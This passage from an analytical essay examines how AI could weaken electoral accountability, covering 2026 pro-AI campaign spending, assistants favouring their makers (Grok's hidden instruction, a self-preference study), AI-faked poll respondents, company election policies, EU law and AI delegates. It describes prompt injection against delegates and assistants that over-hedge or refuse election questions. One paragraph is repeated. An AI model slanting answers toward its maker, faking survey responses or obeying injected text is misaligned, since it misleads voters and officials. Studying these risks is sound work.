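| Jared Moskowitz, House, Florida | $310,000 for | about $857,000 for his opponent | Won |
| Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for | – | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, governor, Florida | over $2 million for | – | Won |

Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost even though his supporters outspent the other side by almost two to one, so the race is poor evidence that the industry bought the result. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Groups in favour of regulation also won some races by attacking candidates. One such group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Republican Aaron Flint of Montana, and both lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who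 lost*).

A win rate is a bad way to judge pro-AI spending. Sledge describes a model the crypto industry used in 2024, in which a group builds a huge fund and uses it to punish a few opponents. If this works, other politicians avoid the subject, and there is no record of the laws they didn't propose. The threat seems to have weakened in 2026. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, as saying that members of Congress will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

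But the industry keeps an advantage even when voters oppose it, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Gridlock usually preserves the status quo, but a gradual loss of human influence through thousands of separate decisions to adopt AI needs no new law, so it can continue while Congress does nothing.

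The advertising also gave voters little to judge. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", and for another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's money also paid for ads on both sides. This is an older kind of omission that doesn't involve a chatbot. Even if everything in such an ad is true, a voter can watch it and never learn that the people who paid for it care about a different subject.

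Donors didn't always get what they paid for. McAdams called for "federal guardrails" on AI, and Donalds supported state rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million because employees he needed were angry about the campaign against Bores. This is the implicit kind of alignment, and it would weaken if AI systems did most of OpenAI's work, because he would depend on fewer employees.

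### Whether assistants favour their makers

Some of the companies whose leaders or money support these networks also run the assistants that voters consult. Slanting an assistant's answers about AI regulation would be a cheaper way to influence elections than advertising, and far harder to detect.

Some evidence suggests that assistants can favour their makers. In February 2025, users found that the hidden instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In a more systematic test, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji asked four models to match words with names. The models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather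 than those of competitors. The preference vanished when the researchers queried the models through APIs, apparently because the models then often didn't identify which company had made them.

The models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through APIs, apparently because the models then often couldn't identify the company that made them.

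Matching words is very different from answering questions about policy, so these results show only that the worry is reasonable. The midterms allow a more direct test, because OpenAI's president and Anthropic back opposite sides on whether Congress should override state AI laws. Researchers could ask ChatGPT and Claude the same hundred questions about the issue, along with models from companies that had stayed out of the fight for comparison, and have people rate the answers without knowing their source. If each assistant leaned towards its maker's side, the makers' influence would be the most likely explanation. If both leaned the same way, the cause could be their training data or the strength of the arguments.

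### What officials hear between elections

Between elections, officials rely on letters, public comments and polls. AI makes all three easier to fake and harder to interpret.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a now primitive language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, and then told the agency what he had done. People he surveyed did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner later sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by GPT-3 and others by people. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only slightly less often.

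Agencies don't count comments as votes, which limits the damage. American law requires them to respond to the significant points that people raise, and a thousand copies of one argument raise no more points than a single copy. The bigger problem may be the time needed to read them all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn of "congested bureaucracy", in which officials have more submissions than they can read. A small group with an unusual and important objection is then less likely to get it noticed.

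Polls are meant to solve this problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask, but many online polls rely on volunteers who answer surveys for small payments. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that kept to an invented identity and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch bots and careless people. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

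Those numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people with a one-point lead, 16 fake answers are enough to reverse the lead. A lopsided result is much harder to change. To turn the 65% opposition to data centres in the August survey into an even split, someone would have had to add 300 fake supporters to a sample of 1,000. That would cost only $15 at five cents each, so the main difficulty would be getting them into the sample without the pollster noticing.

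Unreliable respondents were distorting polls before AI could answer for them. In a 2023 online poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a panel it had recruited by post, the figure was 3%. Recruiting by post makes it harder for bots to sign up, but a real panel member can still let an AI assistant fill in the answers. Recruiting this way is also expensive, so officials in a small city may have only cheaper polls.

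Elections are a check on letters and polls. Even if the polls on data centres are unreliable, real people cast the ballots that approved 40 of 41 measures. If officials come to distrust letters and polls, they will have to wait for election results like these or listen more to the lobbyists and donors who can prove who they are.

### When an accurate vote changes little

Kulveit and colleagues raise another possibility, that votes still accurately reflect what government has done but lose their effect.

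A mayor might win on a promise to bring back human caseworkers, then find that the old ones have left, that only the supplier's system can read the records, and that her own lawyers use an AI system to tell her what the contract allows. Even if nobody misled the voters and officials counted the votes honestly, she may be unable to keep her promise before her term ends. At a national scale, Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a government that buys a model also takes on the values its unelected developer built into it.

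A new mayor with enough time and money could overcome most of this. The more serious argument is that she might have little reason to try. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended political rights partly because they needed their citizens, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies could withdraw those rights with less to lose. Paying everyone an income out of those taxes would protect living standards but might not solve this problem, because people would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

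The best evidence for this comes from research on oil exporters. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that people watch a government more closely when it spends their own money. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Lucy Paler, 2013) tested this in Indonesia by randomly varying whether people thought of their local budget as coming from taxes or from a windfall. Those who thought about taxes did more to monitor the local government.

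Other political scientists doubt that oil causes autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Many oil states were autocracies before they began drilling. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies would also have their institutions in place when AI arrives, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

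Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hinder democracy, but only from the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who collects the money. AI profits go to private companies, which a government has to tax and which can lobby or move abroad. An oil monarchy can become independent of everyone, but a state that relies on taxing AI companies might answer to a few of them instead of its voters, which would be no better for the voters.

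Norway is also only a partial test, because its citizens still staff its hospitals and army and pay high taxes. No government has yet been able to do without most of its people's work, so the comparison covers only one of the ways states depend on their citizens.

Pensioners provide a stronger objection. Most no longer work, they can't serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Politicians still court them because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people the state doesn't need. One could answer that pensioners have working children, and that workers expect to be old one day, so the people a state does need have reasons to defend them. If nobody's work were needed, that support would disappear. But elections would still give politicians a reason to compete for votes unless something else removed it, such as a government refusing to leave office.

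It is easier to judge how close a country is to this point. Voters in the United States still had plenty of leverage in late 2026, when unemployment was 4.2% and a revolt by employees could change how the president of a leading AI company spent his money.

### Whether more direct democracy would help

Direct democracy may not help if elections are losing their effect. Kulveit and colleagues call it "unclear" whether letting citizens decide more things themselves would satisfy people better in the long run, because they worry that culture itself could drift. If AI systems shape what people want, a referendum would turn those wants directly into law.

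Persuasion research gives this some support. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots shifted Americans' views far more on an unfamiliar ballot measure than on the presidential race, where voters could rely on party loyalty.

Direct votes also make policy follow opinion more often. In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), John Matsusaka compared laws with public opinion on ten issues across the American states. They matched only 59% of the time, and matches were more common in states where citizens could put laws on the ballot. But ballot measures would turn distorted opinions into law as readily as sound ones, so their benefit depends on where the opinions came from.

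The argument overlooks that legislators are part of the same culture as voters. They read the same news as everyone else and may use the same assistants. They also need donors. Besley and Prat's reasoning implies that a few hundred legislators should be cheaper to influence than millions of voters, and the AI networks of 2026 put their money into candidates. Ohio's voters banned new data centres in a single vote, whereas their Republican senator, Jon Husted, had voted for tax breaks for the companies that build them.

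That speed also carries a risk. A legislature has hearings, amendments and a second chamber in which someone might notice that public opinion has shifted for a bad reason. If many private conversations with chatbots persuaded Ohioans to lift the ban, they could do so by referendum before anyone outside those conversations had seen the arguments.

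## Choosing measures that keep the channel working

Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Keeping votes responsive to what a government has done is a smaller task, and several partial measures exist for it. Which measure to choose depends on what is going wrong. For example, an assistant that gives every voter the right polling place doesn't help a resident who never hears about the shortfall in her city's pension fund.

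### What assistants will and won't say

Three large AI companies published election rules before the 2026 midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) focus on their chatbots. Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) covers the company's products generally, including search and YouTube.

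| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting procedures | Official data and links inside ChatGPT | A banner that links to TurboVote, plus web search | Official data in AI search features and Gemini |
| Campaign material | No mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | No deceptive campaigns | Advertisers must disclose synthetic content |
| Political balance | Tests its models for bias | Scores of 95% and 96% on its own test | Not covered |

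The companies have done the most work on questions about voting procedures. OpenAI and Google get deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with state and local election officials to collect them. This should prevent some of the outdated answers that auditors found. None of the three companies describes a similar source for information about a government's record. A city could create one by publishing its auditor's findings and its road scores in a form that AI assistants can read. The publisher would have to be independent of the mayor, because official sources also include her press office.

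Links help only if the linked page supports the answer. States United cites a study for *The New York Times* in which the cited sources failed to support 37% to 56% of the answers in Google's AI summaries, depending on the model. The study used general questions rather than questions about elections.

Companies could also train assistants to say when evidence is thin or contradictory, which is where the models in *Polistemics* did worst. But a cautious assistant can hedge about everything. If it calls the evidence "mixed" for every mayor, good or bad, its users learn nothing about any of them. *Polistemics* therefore penalizes models for doubting clear evidence as well as for overstating weak evidence.

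Refusing to answer is the simplest safeguard. Google restricted election answers in Gemini before the 2024 American election. A refusal can't contain an error, and it may send a curious voter to a newspaper, but a voter with little interest in politics will probably stop there. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI and Anthropic now count some refusals against a model when they test for bias. Voluntary rules also protect only the users of companies that write them, and Bernard found that xAI had no clear election policy.

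### Why outsiders have to repeat the tests

A company's own test may not measure what voters need. In April, Anthropic reported that two of its models had searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms, and concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a search can return an outdated page, so these figures don't measure how often the answers were right. In October, outside auditors found that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, although Anthropic disputed part of that test.

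Anthropic's test of balance has a different gap. It checks how consistently and fairly a model treats prompts from across the political spectrum, so a model that defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence would score badly. But a model can still score well if it leaves the pension fund out of its answers to both the mayor's critics and her admirers. OpenAI says it designs its model not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" in order to nudge users, but it is unclear whether that rule covers a fact the model leaves out because few web pages mention it.

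An outside audit could look for such gaps by asking AI models about governments whose performance someone else has measured. Auditors would need to repeat the audit whenever companies change their models, and to keep some questions secret so that companies can't prepare for them. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an answer, an audit of 2,400 answers, the size of the one the Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran in June, would take 200 hours, which is feasible. But *Polistemics* points out that no standard audit exists, even though EU law requires companies to assess AI applications that influence elections.

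### Errors that many voters share

Even if one assistant's answers improve, everyone who uses it is still exposed to its remaining errors. The obvious remedy is to have more assistants, which is also supported by the argument that more outlets make it harder for a government to capture the media. How much adding assistants helps depends on how similar they are.

Suppose each company's assistant has a bias, b, that varies between companies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that voters divide evenly among n companies. The bias across the electorate then has a standard deviation of

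0.1 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where ρ is the correlation between companies' biases, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Five unrelated companies would reduce it from 0.1 to 0.045. If ρ were 0.8, five companies would reduce it only to 0.092, and fifty only to 0.090. New companies therefore add little unless they also use different sources and training methods.

Competition policy can increase the number of AI assistants without adding much variety in the pages they find. Search Engine Journal reports that under an EU decision of July 2026, chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data. This access makes it cheaper to start a rival assistant, but rivals that rank pages as Google does will tend to miss the same pages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from a wider range of suppliers. This could keep smaller companies in business,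 though each extra system costs an agency money to test and maintain.

Another approach is to make the shared source open to inspection, as public voting advice applications do. Citizens, parties and researchers compile the data behind Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, and every user sees the same questionnaire. A party whose position is misdescribed can complain in public. Newer tools such as wahl.chat replace the questionnaire with a chatbot's explanations, which are easier to use but harder to inspect. *Polistemics* cites tests in which AI systems showed deviations of 25% to 54% from parties' official positions.

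These questionnaires match voters to promises, so they currently do little for the feedback loop. A public body could add a second part that lists what the governing parties promised last time, next to an independent auditor's finding on what happened. The governing parties would fight over which promises to include.

Someone has to attend a council meeting before an assistant or a public questionnaire can report on it. Local reporters do this, and the evidence for local reporting is better than for any other measure here. Snyder and Strömberg's study of Congress linked better newspaper coverage to better-informed voters and harder-working representatives. Placing one reporter in each of the roughly 200 American counties without local news would cost $16 million a year, assuming $80,000 per reporter. With only one reporter in a county, every assistant would repeat her mistakes. If the county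 paid her directly, officials could threaten her salary, so the money would have to come from readers, donors or a fund that pays by a fixed formula.

### Campaign bots

Disclosure takes little effort, and voters may have a right to know when AI is being used to change their minds. But it probably won't stop the AI from persuading them. In the candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew the bot's purpose and were persuaded anyway.

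Limits on targeting would also do little to reduce persuasion, because tailoring added less than half a point in the British experiments. They would help by ensuring that drivers and pensioners hear about more of the same record. Small campaigns would bear some of the burden, because they can't afford to contact everyone and use targeting to find the voters who might listen.

AI companies' rules on campaign use differ on messages that are accurate but one-sided. OpenAI bans mass campaign messaging even when it is honest. Anthropic's bans target deception, and its safety test treats a request for campaign content as legitimate. Neither company's rules can stop a campaign from running an open model on its own computers.

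Publishing what bots say would help more, because opponents could reply. Richardson says Google already puts election adverts in a public archive, but an archive would work less well for bots, which rarely give the same answer twice. A campaign could instead publish its instructions to the bot and a random sample of conversations. If the bot makes a particular claim in one of every hundred conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it. An independent body would have to draw the sample, or campaigns would pick the best examples. That body would also have to remove anything that identified voters, who may have told the bot about an illness or a debt.

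### What the law requires

Most existing rules deal with deception, adverts or intent. The table shows whether they would also apply to an assistant that answers accurately but narrows what voters see.

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from | Reaches accurate but narrow answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), systemic-risk duties | Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate | January 2027 for ChatGPT | Possibly |
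| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Makers must assess risks before selling systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |
| EU political advertising regulation | Adverts must show who paid and how much; targeting with personal data needs explicit consent | 10 October 2025 | Only if the answer is a political advert |
| California's bot law | Nobody may use a bot that hides what it is to deceive people and influence their votes | July 2019 | No |
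| State laws on election deepfakes | Labels for deceptive AI-made media, or bans before an election | From 2019, depending on the state | No |

More than half of American states had a deepfake law by 2025. Courts have limited some of them, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two that California had passed the year before. The laws still in force cover fabricated images, audio and video, so an assistant that leaves out the pension fund doesn't break them.

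The AI Act's high-risk category for elections covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. It exempts tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A party's persuasion bot seems to fit this definition, but a general assistant doesn't, because its maker can truthfully say that it is intended to answer questions. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, argues that this test of intent makes it very hard to bring any AI application into the category. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to election systems.

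The DSA comes closest, because its wording doesn't depend on falsehood or intent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quote the duty to deal with "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and the articles that create this duty don't mention disinformation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the law lists media pluralism as a separate risk, and that its focus on how algorithms curate information fits the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

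The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. OpenAI must now have a yearly outside audit and can be fined up to 6% of its revenue for breaches, according to Search Engine Journal.

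Three things could keep the DSA from working on narrow answers. First, the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, but many of its answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. Second, companies write the first assessment themselves. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed large platforms' risk reports and found that they covered disinformation extensively but largely left out other harms to political debate, such as echo chambers and the removal of legitimate political content. Third, there is no agreed way to measure narrowing, so a company can say it found none.

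A law requiring assistants to give complete answers about a government's record would go further, but it would give the government a say in what counts as complete. Bagg, in his defence of elections, wants to keep that sort of tool from incumbents. American courts might also reject such a law as compelled speech. Requiring companies to open their systems to researchers is safer. The DSA does this by letting approved researchers request internal data about risks, and the group AlgorithmWatch is using that right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

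### An experiment to repeat at every election

Access to data would show what assistants told people, but researchers would need an experiment to find out whether votes had become less responsive.

1. **Measure the record.** Researchers choose districts where an independent body has measured something voters care about, such as hospital waits, and sort governments into those with good and bad records.
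2. **Assign AI use.** Several months before the election, they recruit voters and give a random half free access to an assistant, with reminders to use it for political questions. The others keep their usual sources.
3. **Assign true information.** Shortly before the vote, a random half of each group receives an accurate one-page report on the government's record. The rest receive a page about something else.
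4. **Compare the votes.** Afterwards, researchers ask everyone how they voted. A vote fits the record if it supports a government with a good record or opposes one with a bad record.

The response is how much the report raises the share of votes that fit the record. The table gives invented results for one group without AI and for two kinds of assistant.

| What voters use | Votes that fit, without the report | Votes that fit, with the report | Response |
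|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sources | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| AI that makes people slower to change their minds | 52% | 56% | 4 points |
| AI that had already told them the facts | 56% | 58% | 2 points |

The last assistant is the best of the three, but it has the lowest response because its users had less left to learn. A fall in response is therefore a bad sign only if AI users who haven't seen the report judge no better than other voters. Researchers would have to state this rule before seeing the data.

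The experiment needs many people because it looks for a difference between two differences. With a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the share in a group of n people has a variance of about 0.25/n. The change in response combines four such shares, so its variance is 1/n and its standard error is 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level, that change must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

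n = (2.8/change)².

| Change in response | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 19,600 | about 78,500 |
| 5 points | about 3,140 | about 12,600 |

If the normal response is only six points, an assistant could remove a third of it and the smaller study would probably not detect the loss. Detecting a two-point change in average support for the government would take only a quarter as many people as detecting a two-point change in the response. This may be one reason researchers have mostly measured averages.

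Some people offered free access will ignore it, and some in the other group will use AI anyway. If the offer raises AI use by only 40 percentage points, a two-point change among users becomes a 0.8-point difference between the groups, and each group needs about 122,600 people. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce that number by almost two thirds if their answers had a correlation of 0.8 with their eventual votes.

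At an assumed $20 per participant, the version with 78,500 people would cost about $1.6 million. Researchers would also have to avoid changing who wins. If they spread the study over 400 districts, they would give the report to about 100 people in each, and a six-point response would affect about six votes per district. Six votes could still decide a very close district race or a local election.

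The result would give regulators the measure that the DSA lacks. For example, if AI users responded less in two elections in a row, the Commission could ask the company what it planned to change, and the next round would show whether the change had worked.

### AI delegates

For a voter who thinks only of herself, reading the city budget is worth about two cents. An AI delegate, which would learn one person's political views and act on them, could read it for her. It might warn her about a cut to her bus route or send the council a comment in her name. Unlike the other measures, it would also give citizens a way to keep up if officials start using AI to draft laws faster than people can read them.

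In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested whether models can learn people's views well enough. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 proposals from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals. The models also improved estimates of what all participants wanted when only a sample had answered. This is promising, but the rule was a crude baseline, and predicting which of two proposals someone will pick is much easier than arguing for their interests.

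The main objection is that delegates increase reliance on the channel they are supposed to repair. Suppose 52% of citizens oppose a plan to replace benefits caseworkers with software. If each delegate has a 20% chance of getting its user's view wrong, and the errors are independent, 51.2% of delegates still oppose the plan and it fails. If the delegates instead share a model that misreads just 5% of opponents as supporters and makes no other mistakes, opposition falls to 49.4% and the plan passes.

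Delegates are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone words a contribution so that it changes how the AI system behaves. When a model summarises what a group thinks, an attack can amplify one view or suppress another. Gudiño-Rosero studied these attacks using data from a British deliberative experiment and found that their success varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument. He also worked on detecting attacks and training models to resist them, but a delegate that constantly reads public documents would give attackers many chances.

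A delegate that alerts its user and leaves the decision to her would avoid much of this, but would take more of her time. If people do let delegates act for them, the supplier could ask each user for her own view on a random one in twenty issues before showing her what the delegate would say. If users' views differed from their delegates' in the same direction across many users, that would point to a shared bias. But someone who gets all her political news from her delegate may agree with it for that reason alone, so researchers would still need to compare her with citizens who have no delegate.
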